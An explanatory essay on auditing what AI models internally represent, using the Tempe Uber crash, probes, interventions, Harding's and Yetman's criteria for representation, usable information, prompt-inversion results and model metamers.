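# How to check what an AI model internally represents

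## When one part of a model relies on another part's summary

Most AI models work in stages. An early stage turns a photograph or a page of text into a summary, and later stages work from that summary instead of the original. People who inspect the model also start from the summary, and they need another method, often a second model, to turn it into a statement they can check.

Researchers call the summary a representation when it stands for some property of the input or of the world, though they disagree about the exact conditions. A downstream component is any part of the system that receives the representation instead of the raw input. A reader is any method or model that turns the system's internal numbers into a checkable statement. The summary can be wrong, a downstream component can fail to use it, and a reader can produce an incorrect statement about it.

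### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was a test car that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what that system computed in the last seconds before the crash.

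Radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detected objects around the car. A perception process tracked each object and labelled it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The system then predicted the object's path from its past positions and a goal based on its label. For example, an object labelled "vehicle" in a traffic lane normally got the goal of driving along that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, and the system treated it as standing still. The car planned its motion around these predictions.

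Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the object's past positions and predicted afresh from the new label, a rule that investigators also describe in NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The label changed often:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
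| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The woman was crossing the road all this time. The system did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and then, as designed, it delayed braking for one second so that the human operator could take over. The car hit her at 39 mph, and the system had logged no sensor failure.

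More than a wrong label contributed to her death. The prediction step received positions as well as labels, and the system did not assign the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk even to objects it labelled pedestrians. It could have predicted such a crossing from her measured speed, but only if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to watch the road, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

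After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, and to allow for people crossing mid-block. In Uber's simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. It also labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before that moment, so we can't tell from the simulation how much of the benefit came from the better label and how much from better use of the positions.

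### From pixels to activations

Investigators could follow the Uber system's summary because it included a few words in a log. A neural network's summary is harder to inspect because it is a list of numbers with no labels to show what they represent. Each layer of the network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. The list a layer computes for a given input is called its activation.

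Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are a useful example because their parts are easy to tell apart. Vo (2026) divides them into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on these models. An encoder is a network that turns raw input into activations that other parts use. A common type of visual encoder cuts the picture into small squares, say 16 by 16 pixels, and computes a list of numbers for each square. In many models, the joining mechanism is a small network called the connector, which converts those lists into the format the language model takes as input.

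Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole path as one formula:

VLM(x, σ) = LM(FLAT(CONN(ψ(x)), φ(σ)))

Here x is the picture and σ is the text of the question. The encoder ψ processes the picture, CONN is the connector, and φ turns the question's words into lists of numbers. FLAT joins the picture's lists and the question's lists into one sequence, and the language model LM writes its answer from that sequence. Because x appears only inside ψ, the language model never receives the pixels.

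The sizes vary a good deal between models. In LLaVA, an openly available vision-language model, the encoder produces 576 lists of 1,024 numbers, and the connector turns them into 576 lists of 4,096. The connector in Idefics2 reduces 576 lists to 64. In other designs, the language model has extra layers that take in the encoder's output, and there is no connector of this kind.

### The chain and its three questions

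The Uber car and the vision-language model share a structure with four stages:

W (world) → X (sensor input) → H (representation) → R (reader or downstream component)

In Tempe, W was a woman walking across a road, X was the radar, lidar and camera data, H was the label and the track, and R was the step that predicted her path. In a vision-language model, W is the scene in front of the camera, X is the pixels, H is an activation in the encoder or connector, and R is the language model. R can also be a researcher's tool attached to the same activation. Three questions about this chain are easy to confuse, but they have separate answers.

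A representation is *accurate* if what the activation stands for is true of the input or the world. The label "vehicle" was false of the woman in Tempe. Vo describes vision-language models as reasoning over an abstract representation of the state of the world. That is a fair account of what designers aim for, but one has to measure whether a particular activation matches a particular scene.

One part of a model can encode a fact that the next part doesn't use. A fact is encoded in an activation if some reader can recover it from there, and it is used if it affects, through that activation, what the model does next. The Uber system had measured the woman's earlier positions, but its predictions didn't use them after each change of label. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) documents a similar gap in six vision-language models, where the encoder registers some image changes that don't affect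 the answer.

A reader's statement about an activation is accurate if it matches what the activation represents, even if that representation is false. For example, an investigator might report that the Uber system had classified the woman as a vehicle. This would be an accurate reading of a false representation, and anyone who wants to know why the car kept going needs that report. A reader that changed the label to "pedestrian" would misreport what the system represented, even though the woman was a pedestrian.

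### The data-processing inequality

The chain puts a limit on every reader, however sophisticated. Suppose that R receives only H, and that H comes only from X. Write I(W; H) for the mutual information between W and H, which is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero when the two are unrelated. For a yes/no fact whose two answers are equally common, it is at most one bit. Then

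I(W; R) ≤ I(W; H) ≤ I(W; X)

R cannot hold more information about the world than H does, and H cannot hold more than the sensor input did. This is the data-processing inequality, which *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) connects with the saying "garbage in, garbage out".

The proof is short. One can count the information that H and R jointly hold about W in either order:

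I(W; H) + I(W; R | H) = I(W; R) + I(W; H | R)

The vertical bar means "given that one already knows". Everything in R comes from H, so R adds nothing about W once H is known, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(W; R) is at most I(W; H).

A bigger reader, a longer chain of reasoning, or a longer list of numbers therefore cannot restore what the representation has lost. For example, LLaVA's connector turns about 590,000 numbers into about 2.4 million, but the larger set holds no more information about the picture than the smaller one.

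The limit no longer applies when R has another source. A language model receives the question along with the picture, and "What colour is the fire engine?" already suggests that there is probably a fire engine and that it is probably red. If we count only the information R contains beyond the question Q, then I(W; R | Q) ≤ I(W; H | Q), provided that R has no source besides H and Q. *MIRL* (2026) applies this conditional form to models that first describe a picture in words and then reason to an answer, using it to limit the answer's information about the picture to what the description contains. The paper's qualification that this is "by analogy" is right, because in the design that Li and colleagues formalise, the picture's lists stay in the sequence while the model writes, so the answer can draw on them without going through the description.

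For the same reason, H has to include everything that passes from one stage to the next. In the Uber system, the positions went through along with the label, so treating H as the label alone would give the wrong limit.

A model can also be right without any information. If it answers "yellow" whenever it is asked the colour of a banana, it will be right about most bananas. But because the answer never varies, it has zero mutual information with the colour of the banana in the picture.

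The inequality also doesn't account for how easy the information is to use. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, found that simple classifiers do better when they work from the deeper layers of an image classifier, even though those layers cannot hold more information about the picture than earlier ones. In ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, the error of such a classifier fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last layer they tested. Their explanation is that networks make information convenient to compute with, and they compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but only the picture would be useful to someone in danger from the lion.

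*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proves this point formally. It defines information relative to an agent who must learn from limited data. The data-processing inequality fails for this quantity, so processing can make data more informative to the agent. A poor result from one reader is therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing from an activation, since the fact may be there in a form that the reader can't extract.

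### One report, two possible faults

Suppose a model represents a yes/no fact, such as whether a photograph contains a bicycle, and both answers are equally common. The representation is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true. The reader reports the representation's content correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the representation's errors. The report is true if both stages are right, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or if both are wrong and the errors cancel out, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so it is true 82% of the time.

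The remaining 18% of reports are false. In 9% of cases the representation is wrong and the reader reports it faithfully, and in another 9% the representation is right but the reader misreports it. Because these false reports look identical, someone who checks every report against the photographs will learn that 82% are correct but not which stage to repair. A perfect reader with a representation that is right 82% of the time would produce the same score, and so would a perfect representation with a reader that is right 82% of the time.

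The inequality holds in this example. The representation carries about 0.53 bits about the bicycle, and the report about 0.32.

This result depends on the two stages making errors independently. If both stages failed on exactly the same photographs, the errors would always cancel and every report would be true. But a reader that has only this yes/no representation cannot identify which photographs the representation got wrong, so its reports can be true at most 90% of the time. A higher score would suggest that the reader has another source, or that the activation holds more information about the bicycle than a single yes or no.

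### Measuring inside the chain

To tell the two faults apart, researchers have to measure at H itself. The most common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Huang's Stanford lecture, *Model Analysis and Interpretability*, describes the steps: choose a concept, collect inputs with known labels, train the classifier on activations from one place in the model, and test it on new inputs. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers because researchers train them separately, without changing the model.

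Probe results depend on which part of the model is probed. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that probes recovered the positions of objects in charts perfectly from the vision encoders of three models, but less well from the language models' layers.

Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is a perfectly reversed one. If a probe for bicycles gives scores of 0.9 and 0.6 to two photographs with a bicycle, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two without, it ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75.

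A high probe score shows that a model encodes a fact, but Huang warns that probes do not show whether the model uses it. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) acknowledges the same limit in its own, more careful probing method, which gives only an upper bound on the information a model extracts from a representation.

Researchers test whether a model uses an activation through an intervention, which means deliberately changing the activation to see how the output changes. In Huang's example, a language model is asked whether an item at $5.80 costs between $10.20 and $18.70. The right answer is no, because the price is below the lower limit. The researcher then replaces the activation that seems to encode whether the price is above the lower limit with the same activation from a run on another question, where the price was above it. If the model uses that activation as the researcher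 supposes, its answer should change to yes.

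## What makes an internal state a representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any activation inside a network a representation, whether or not it stands for anything. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more narrowly, for a state that stands for something and helps explain what the system does. Researchers rely on this narrower sense when they suggest, for example, that a model misjudged a sentence because it treated a noun as a verb.

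Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned the narrower sense into criteria that researchers can test. Her setting is a system S that performs a task D, where D is a set of inputs plus a measure of how good each output is. An input s produces an activation h(s) at some place in the system, and h(D) is the collection of activations that all the inputs produce. Z is a property of the inputs, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The activations h(D) represent Z if they meet three criteria:

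- Information: the pattern of activations h(D) bears information about Z.
- Use: the system S uses that information to perform the task D.
- Misrepresentation: it should be possible, at least in principle, for the activation h(s) to misrepresent Z with respect to an input s in D.

Information belongs to the whole collection of activations, because a single activation is informative only to someone who knows how activations vary with the inputs. Misrepresentation happens on a particular input. Harding presents the criteria as components that many philosophical theories share. She doesn't claim they are necessary and sufficient, but she thinks experimental researchers could treat them as a rough definition.

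### Testing for a plural subject

Suppose a language model has to continue "The man with the children". The verb should be "is", because the subject is "man", even though the nearest noun is plural. We suspect that an activation in a middle layer tracks whether the subject is plural.

Harding's test for information is a probe, scored by its cross-entropy loss, which is large when the probe gives a low probability to the right label. Write H(Z) for the uncertainty about the subject's number before anyone looks at the activation, and H(Z | h) for the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information is the difference between them, and a probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so

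I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is one bit. If a probe's expected loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

A state can meet the information criterion without meeting the other two. For example, the probe might recover whether the subject is singular or plural from one activation, while the verb form computed in later layers depends on a different activation. Erasing the first activation would then not affect the verb.

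To test whether the model uses an activation's information about grammatical number, a researcher removes some of that information, leaves the activation's other information alone, and checks which verb form the model produces. Harding calls this an *ablate* intervention. Nobody knows how the later layers get the number out of the activation, so Harding uses probes as substitutes for those layers. The researcher trains several successful probes that the later layers might plausibly resemble, such as simple linear ones, and the intervention has to make all of them less certain about number. If a probe gave "singular" a probability of 99% before the change and 50% after it, its uncertainty rose from about 0.08 bits to 1 bit.

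The same activation also carries other information, perhaps including which noun is the subject. If the intervention damages that information too, the model may give "is" and "are" similar probabilities because it can no longer identify whether the verb belongs to "man" or "children". The researcher would then wrongly attribute the change to information about number. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give roughly the same predictions after the intervention as before it. Nobody can check every other property, so she treats the evidence from any real experiment as a matter of degree.

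The output also has to get worse in the expected way. A referee gave Harding an example with invented probabilities. Before the ablation, the model gives "is" 99% and "are" 1%. If it gives each of them 50% afterwards, it has lost the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. If it instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its output may be worse, but it still picks a singular verb, so the change is no evidence that the model was using that information.

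The test for misrepresentation starts with an error in the model's output. Suppose the model writes "The man with the children are", and the probes classify the subject as plural. The researcher changes the activation until the probes move towards "singular", and again tries to hold other properties steady. Harding calls this a *correct* intervention. If "is" becomes more likely, the activation had misrepresented the subject's number. If the verb stays the same, the error may come from another part of the model, or the intervention may not have changed the information about number that later layers use.

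Copying in an activation from another sentence, as in Huang's price example, is a weaker test of misrepresentation. Harding points out that it works only if the copied activation represents its own sentence correctly, which the researcher has to assume.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt Harding's criteria but reverse the last test. They propose patching information about a property into the activation for an input that lacks it, then checking whether the model becomes more likely to make the corresponding mistake. This is easier because it doesn't require a naturally occurring error. But it adds little to the use criterion, since if the later layers use an activation to determine grammatical number, patching in the wrong number will usually produce the wrong verb form. Unlike Harding's test, which can show that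 a state was wrong about a particular sentence, theirs shows only that a state could be wrong.

### States that cannot be wrong

Suppose a language model has an internal state that switches on whenever any noun in the subject phrase is plural. The state carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural, because plural subjects always switch it on. Later layers use it to choose the verb. It also switches on for "The man with the children", so the model writes "are" instead of "is".

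The state is wrong about this sentence if it represents "the subject is plural", but right if it represents "there is a plural noun here", in which case the error is in how the later layers use it. We could also say that the state represents whatever switches it on. It would then meet the information and use criteria, but it could never be wrong, so there would be no point in measuring its accuracy.

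An accuracy check needs a state that could have been wrong, and many things that carry information can't be wrong. Green leaves carry information about past sunlight, but it would be odd to ask whether a leaf is wrong about how much sunlight there was.

A wrong representation is also different from a missing one. If the activations carry no information about grammatical number, they don't represent it, so misrepresentation can't explain the wrong verb form.

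### Faces in electrical outlets

It is harder to tell a wrong representation of one thing from a correct representation of something else. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a survey of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the concept, discuss a well-known example. People often see faces in electrical outlets. The fusiform face area is a region of the human brain that responds to faces, and the survey supposes, for the sake of argument, that face-like objects produce exactly the same activity there as real faces. (The study that supplied their pictures did find differences.)

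The region's response to an outlet could be a false representation of a face or a true representation of "a face or something that looks like one". The activity carries reliable information about the wider category, so correlation alone gives us no reason to call the response an error. Baker and colleagues account for error by also considering the region's task. If that task is to help identify other people, responding to an outlet fails at the task, and we can call the response a misrepresentation.

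They also describe an error that comes from the reader's limits. The patterns for faces and for face-like objects, such as electrical outlets, might differ in a way that only a complicated reader could detect. If the next brain area can only add up weighted signals, it will mistake some outlets for faces, even though the patterns contain the information needed to tell them apart.

These possibilities correspond to different concepts of representation, which the survey sorts into three levels:

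| Level | A state represents a property if | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Information | it carries information about the property | nothing |
| Usable | the information is relevant to the system's goals, or in a format that a downstream component could use, or both | the state fails to serve the task, or a limited reader confuses two cases |
| Used | it affects what the system does | the state causes behaviour that would suit a different situation |

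An internal state can contain relevant information without having it in an easily readable format, and vice versa. The signals that leave the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, which is relevant to almost everything the person does, but a simple reader can't extract it. A rat's brain might hold easily readable information about the texture of a maze's walls, which is useless for finding the way to the food but becomes useful if the rat wants to climb out.

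There is evidence that the brain uses the activity in its face area. Electrically stimulating the area makes people see face-like things, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities.

Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound has stored something that may not affect their behaviour until they learn the language, so a researcher who studies learning may need the "usable" concept rather than the "used" one. Problems arise when a researcher has evidence for one level and draws a conclusion at another. Visitors to the survey's poster at a 2024 conference were asked which level they think at and which they publish at. Some said they think at a higher level than they publish at, and nobody said the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but the result is what one would expect if it is easier to show that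 a brain or a network contains information than to show that it uses that information.

### Does a representation have to be able to be wrong?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses criteria similar to Harding's information and use criteria but drops the misrepresentation criterion. For Yetman, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is "robust" if small changes in the surroundings don't disrupt it. He considers these four conditions jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary.

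Harding's reasons for including misrepresentation amount to the following argument:

Premise 1: Researchers say that a model represents things partly in order to explain, and then fix, its failures.

Premise 2: A model sometimes fails because an activation causes the later layers, which are working normally, to process the input as if it had a property it lacks.

Premise 3: Only a state that can be incorrect can explain a failure in this way.

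Conclusion: An account of representation should leave room for misrepresentation.

Yetman replies with two maps of Toronto:

Premise 1: The case for the criterion is that correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure.

Premise 2: An accurate map can produce failure. A driver who lines up the compass rose the wrong way round will reliably get lost.

A driver can succeed with an inaccurate map. If a map shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly, a driver who stays on the highways will do as well as one with a perfect map.

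Whether a model represents something correctly does not by itself explain its success or failure, because the result also depends on the algorithm that uses the representation.

Conclusion: The possibility of misrepresentation doesn't belong on a list of criteria for diagnosing a representation.

Yetman's map examples do refute an earlier claim of Harding's. In the 2023 version, Harding described misrepresentation as precisely what explains a model's failure on a given input, but the driver with the reversed compass fails even though the map has no errors. In the later version, Harding calls misrepresentation "one source of failure" and adds that it typically, but not always, makes the output worse. Harding's argument depends only on this weaker claim, which is compatible with Yetman's examples.

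Yetman's conclusion also doesn't follow from his premises. Harding's criterion requires that a state could be wrong, but the state's errors don't have to correspond to the system's failures. The highways map is a counterexample only because it gets the side streets wrong, so it meets the criterion that Yetman wants to drop.

He also argues in a footnote that knowledge is a representational state that can't misrepresent, because nobody can know something false. This seems to me a point about the word "knowledge". A winning lottery ticket can't lose, but the same ticket could have lost in a different draw. Similarly, a state that counts as knowledge could have been false, and then we would have called it a mistaken belief.

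Yetman's objection to Harding's reliance on a particular task is stronger. Harding could reply to the highways example that the map has no error relevant to highway driving, since applying her *correct* intervention to the side streets wouldn't improve the journey. But then the map's errors don't count until somebody leaves the highway. Yetman thinks having a map of Toronto should help explain trips between any two points in the city, not only the trip from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. This matters in practice when checking AI models, because a false state that does no harm on the test inputs could do harm on others. Harding's framework lets researchers choose the task's inputs and measure of success, so they can broaden the task, but then someone has to decide how broad it needs to be.

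The reversed compass raises a different problem, which Baker and colleagues call misuse. People who put on prism glasses, which shift or flip what they see, at first reach to the wrong side of an object, even though their visual system still contains good information about where it is. Baker and colleagues suggest treating misuse as another kind of misrepresentation, whereas Yetman holds that the representation is accurate and the error is in how it is used. The difference matters when researchers try to repair a model. If the model's later layers read the number signal backwards, a researcher could get the right verb by changing the activation so that it represents the wrong number. Someone who checked only the output would mistakenly think this had corrected the representation.

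Yetman is right that an error in a representation doesn't explain a failure until we know how the system uses the representation. But measuring accuracy still requires a state that can be wrong, whether or not the definition of a representation includes that requirement.

### When an exception fits the model better

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, apply all three criteria to a worked example. Roughly, on their account, a network implements a simpler algorithm when changes to matching parts of the two have matching effects.

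The example is a puzzle with two shapes and two faces. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple algorithm uses one variable to record whether the shapes match and another to record whether the facial expressions match, then compares the two to get the answer. The face variable carries information about whether the expressions match, and the algorithm uses that information to answer. The variable can also misrepresent the faces. If both are smiling and we set it to "different", the algorithm gives the wrong answer.

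Geiger and colleagues argue that if a neural network behaves almost exactly like this algorithm, the information and use criteria carry over to the matching parts of the network. Misrepresentation is harder to carry over. Suppose that two faces differ, but the network goes into the state it normally has for matching faces and gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that the network misrepresented the faces, but we could also write a second algorithm with this exception built in. It would fit the network perfectly, and its face variable would stand for "the expressions match, or it is this particular pair". Under this second algorithm, the network would still give the wrong answer without any of its internal states being wrong.

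This is the outlet problem again, because under the algorithm that fits the network better, the wrong answer no longer counts as an error. To keep counting it as one, we need a reason to prefer the simpler algorithm despite its worse fit. Geiger and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The larger system might treat the wrong answer as a mistake and tend to correct it, or the simpler algorithm might better predict what the network does with new inputs. For example, someone who has learned the general puzzle should also be able to solve it with up and down arrows in place of the faces. If they can't, the internal state stood at most for sameness within a limited range of things.

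We can apply the prediction test to the plural-subject example. If the model usually writes "is" after phrases like "The dog near the cats" and only occasionally writes "are", then "the subject is plural" describes the state well, and the occasional errors are misrepresentations. If the model nearly always writes "are", then "there is a plural noun here" predicts its behaviour better. On that description, the state is accurate and the model is using the wrong information to choose its verbs. Someone who starts from the task, as Baker and colleagues do with the outlet, could still say that the state is supposed to track the subject and does so badly. The experiments can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what the state is supposed to do.

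### What an auditor has to specify

An auditor who wants to check whether a model "represents plurals accurately" therefore has some decisions to make before collecting any data.

The auditor has to name the property and say how to find its true value. "The subject is plural" and "there is a plural noun here" are both true of "The dogs", but only the second is true of "The man with the children". If the two properties agree on every test sentence, no score can distinguish them. Harding suggests looking for inputs on which such properties differ, but accepts that when properties are correlated in the training data, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

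The auditor also has to name the layer and position of the activation and the downstream component that receives it, because the same state can stand for different things to different users. Baker and colleagues mention that a security system could use recordings of brain activity as a personal signature, whatever the activity was doing for the person. An auditor's probe is also an outside user, so what it reads from an activation may differ from what the activation stands for to a component inside the model.

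Finally, the auditor has to specify the task, because the task determines what counts as an error. Suppose a vision model has a state that activates for both faces and electrical outlets. Its response to an outlet is an error in a camera that focuses on people, but correct in an app that collects pictures of objects that look like faces.

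## Which differences in the input a representation keeps and which it loses

A summary can fail by treating different situations as the same, or by treating the same situation as different. Suppose three taxis leave one street corner in a city with a regular grid, and each drives two blocks. One goes north and then east, another goes east and then north, and both end up at the same corner. The last taxi goes north twice and ends up somewhere else. Here are three ways to summarise the trips:

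| Summary | North, east | East, north | North, north |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks driven | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Blocks north and blocks east | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Full list of moves | north, east | east, north | north, north |

Summarizing a taxi's route by the number of blocks driven gives two different corners the same summary, so reading "2" as a particular corner must be wrong for at least one taxi. Counting the blocks in each direction gives every corner exactly one summary. The full list of moves loses no information, but it gives one corner two different summaries, so a component that has learned the way to the station from "north, east" may fail when given "east, north".

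If a representation merges two different inputs, whether that is an error depends on the property we care about. For example, if a meter charges by the block, the number of blocks is all we need to calculate the charge, so inputs with the same number of blocks can safely be merged.

### Rebuilding a text from one activation

If an activation is enough to reliably rebuild the whole input, it has kept every difference between inputs. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes one activation per token. The activation at the last token is especially important because the model predicts the next token from it.

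In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) try to rebuild a passage from that one activation. They run a Wikipedia passage through a model and keep only the last token's activation at one layer. A small trained network, the adapter, converts this activation into the input format of a second language model, which then writes out a passage. The researchers compare this passage with the original. They trained the adapter on 640,000 passages and tested it on 1,000 new ones.

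Roughly half of the tokens in 16-token passages could be recovered. Less of the exact wording was recovered as passages got longer. With Llama-3.1-8B, a word-overlap score fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to about 0.36 for 64-token passages. The topic was preserved better. In a smaller model, word overlap was only 0.30 for passages of 128 and 256 tokens, but a language model judge still rated the topic match at 0.68 or more out of 1.

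One passage was about the 18 films submitted for the foreign-language prize at the 37th Academy Awards. The rebuilt version was about 14 films at the 80th. The activation may have lost these numbers, or it may have kept them in a form that the adapter couldn't extract. Either way, the second model would have filled in plausible ones. As a control, Zhao and colleagues paired activations with unrelated passages, and the scores fell sharply. So the second model did more than write typical Wikipedia sentences, but the control doesn't show that every detail came from the activation.

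Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, recovered much less. He trained small language models, froze them, and trained a decoder to rebuild texts of up to 512 tokens from the last activation. The decoder got 5.0% of the tokens right for a trained transformer, the standard type of language model, and 4.7% for an untrained one. When he instead trained the transformer to reproduce its own input, the decoder got 43% right, and with another architecture it got 92%. A single activation can therefore hold far more of the text than it does after ordinary training.

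The two results are compatible. Badger's texts were much longer, and his score counts a token only if it is in the right position, whereas the word-overlap score ignores order. He also has a plausible explanation for the poor recovery: predicting the next token usually takes only a few earlier tokens, which the model can access directly, so there is little need to store the whole text in one activation.

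### The claim that language models never merge two prompts

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these results. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the function from a prompt to its last-token activation is injective with probability one, which means that different prompts always give different activations.

The proof takes two different prompts, s and s′, and writes r(s; θ) for the last-token activation in a model with weights θ. The squared distance between the two activations is

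d(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide exactly when d(θ) is zero. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Every component of the model is real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness, so d is too. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.
2. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can choose weights that separate the prompts. For example, if the prompts first differ at an early token, one attention head can copy that token into the final activation.
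3. Training starts from random weights, and a random draw has zero probability of landing in a set with no volume.
4. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it can't squash a region with volume into a set without any. The probability of a collision is therefore still zero after any finite number of steps.

Since there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result holds for all of them at once. Someone could still deliberately make two prompts produce the same representation, for instance by giving two tokens identical starting vectors.

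The researchers also looked for collisions in real models by comparing 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found none. The closest pair in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart, a thousand times their threshold for a collision. Storing each weight in only 4 bits didn't produce collisions either. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions when the activations are rounded to 8 bits, but some at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. The proof assumes exact numbers, so the precision with which a system stores its activations matters.

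Nikolaou and colleagues use the theorem to build SIPIT, a method that recovers a prompt from its activations. An activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so SIPIT can work through the prompt in order. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first activation, then does the same for each later token. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying the candidates in random order took more than an hour.

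SIPIT needs the activations at every position. The last activation alone is enough in principle, but the researchers leave an efficient method for that case to future work. Their claim is therefore consistent with the poor recovery that Badger found. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a later study of the same problem, similarly explains that injectivity guarantees a single correct answer and that the difficulty is computing it.

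I think we learn less about representations from injectivity than the word "lossless" suggests. Injectivity holds even for random weights, before the model has learned anything. Badger points out that each text in any finite collection is almost guaranteed to get its own activation. He therefore counts a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse with feasible compute, which he sets at about 24 hours on one H100 chip.

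A representation can also keep every word of the input and still be inaccurate. Suppose a model writes "The man with the children are" because its activations misrepresent the subject as plural. SIPIT could still recover the exact prompt from those activations.

### Usable information

The next layer of a model can't run SIPIT. It can only apply its own weights to the activation, so we need a measure of information that depends on the computation used to extract it.

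Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide one. Let V be the set of predictors that a reader is able to use, and let Y be the property it has to predict from an activation h. Write H_V(Y) for the lowest expected loss that any predictor in V can achieve without seeing h, and H_V(Y | h) for the lowest it can achieve after seeing h. The loss is the same cross-entropy loss as for a probe. Usable information is the improvement:

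I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary (Shannon) mutual information. With a smaller V, the two can differ greatly.

In the puzzle with two faces, the question is whether their expressions match. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, a and b, where a is 1 if the left face is smiling and 0 if not, and b is the same for the right face. If all four combinations are equally common, the activation carries one bit of Shannon information about the answer, because a and b determine whether the faces match.

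Now suppose we read the activation with a simple linear probe, which turns a weighted sum of a and b into a probability. Neither face's expression alone helps predict whether the two match. The probe does best by always giving "match" a probability of 50%, so its loss is one bit with or without the activation, and the usable information is zero.

Suppose the next layer adds a third number, the product ab. The answer is now a weighted sum, because

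match = 1 − a − b + 2ab

The same kind of probe can now get as close to certainty as we like, so the usable information rises to one bit. The extra processing has increased only the usable information, because the Shannon information was already one bit. Xu and colleagues give encryption as an example. If the key is public, an encrypted message contains as much Shannon information as the original text, but nobody without enormous computing power can extract any of that information until someone decrypts the message.

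*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies this definition to neural networks and repeats the warning that a highly nonlinear encoding can contain a lot of total information but little usable information.

A reconstruction score therefore measures how much a particular decoder can recover from an activation. The adapter in *Rep2Text* and the language model behind it can do far more computation than one layer, so they may recover a word that the model's next layer could not. An auditor who wants to know what the next component could recover from an activation should test decoders about as powerful as that component.

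### Images that a model can't tell apart

Researchers can also start from the merges and search for different inputs that give the same activation. Vision scientists call such inputs metamers, which *MAME*, a study that searches for them with feedback from people, defines as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for image classifiers in these steps:

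1. Run a photograph through the model and record the activations at one stage.
2. Start a new image as random noise.
3. Adjust its pixels little by little, without changing the model, until it gives nearly the same activations as the photograph.
4. Check the match. The activations must be much more alike than those of random pairs of photographs, and the model must put both images in the same category.
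5. Ask people which of 16 categories the new image belongs to.

Each stage works only from the stage before it, so a match at one stage carries through to all the later ones.

The researchers tested ten vision models. People recognised the metamers less often as the matched stage got deeper, and at the last stages they did little better than guessing, which would be right about 6% of the time. Many of the images looked like noise to them, but the models classified the metamers as accurately as the photographs. Two speech-recognition models gave a similar result with sounds.

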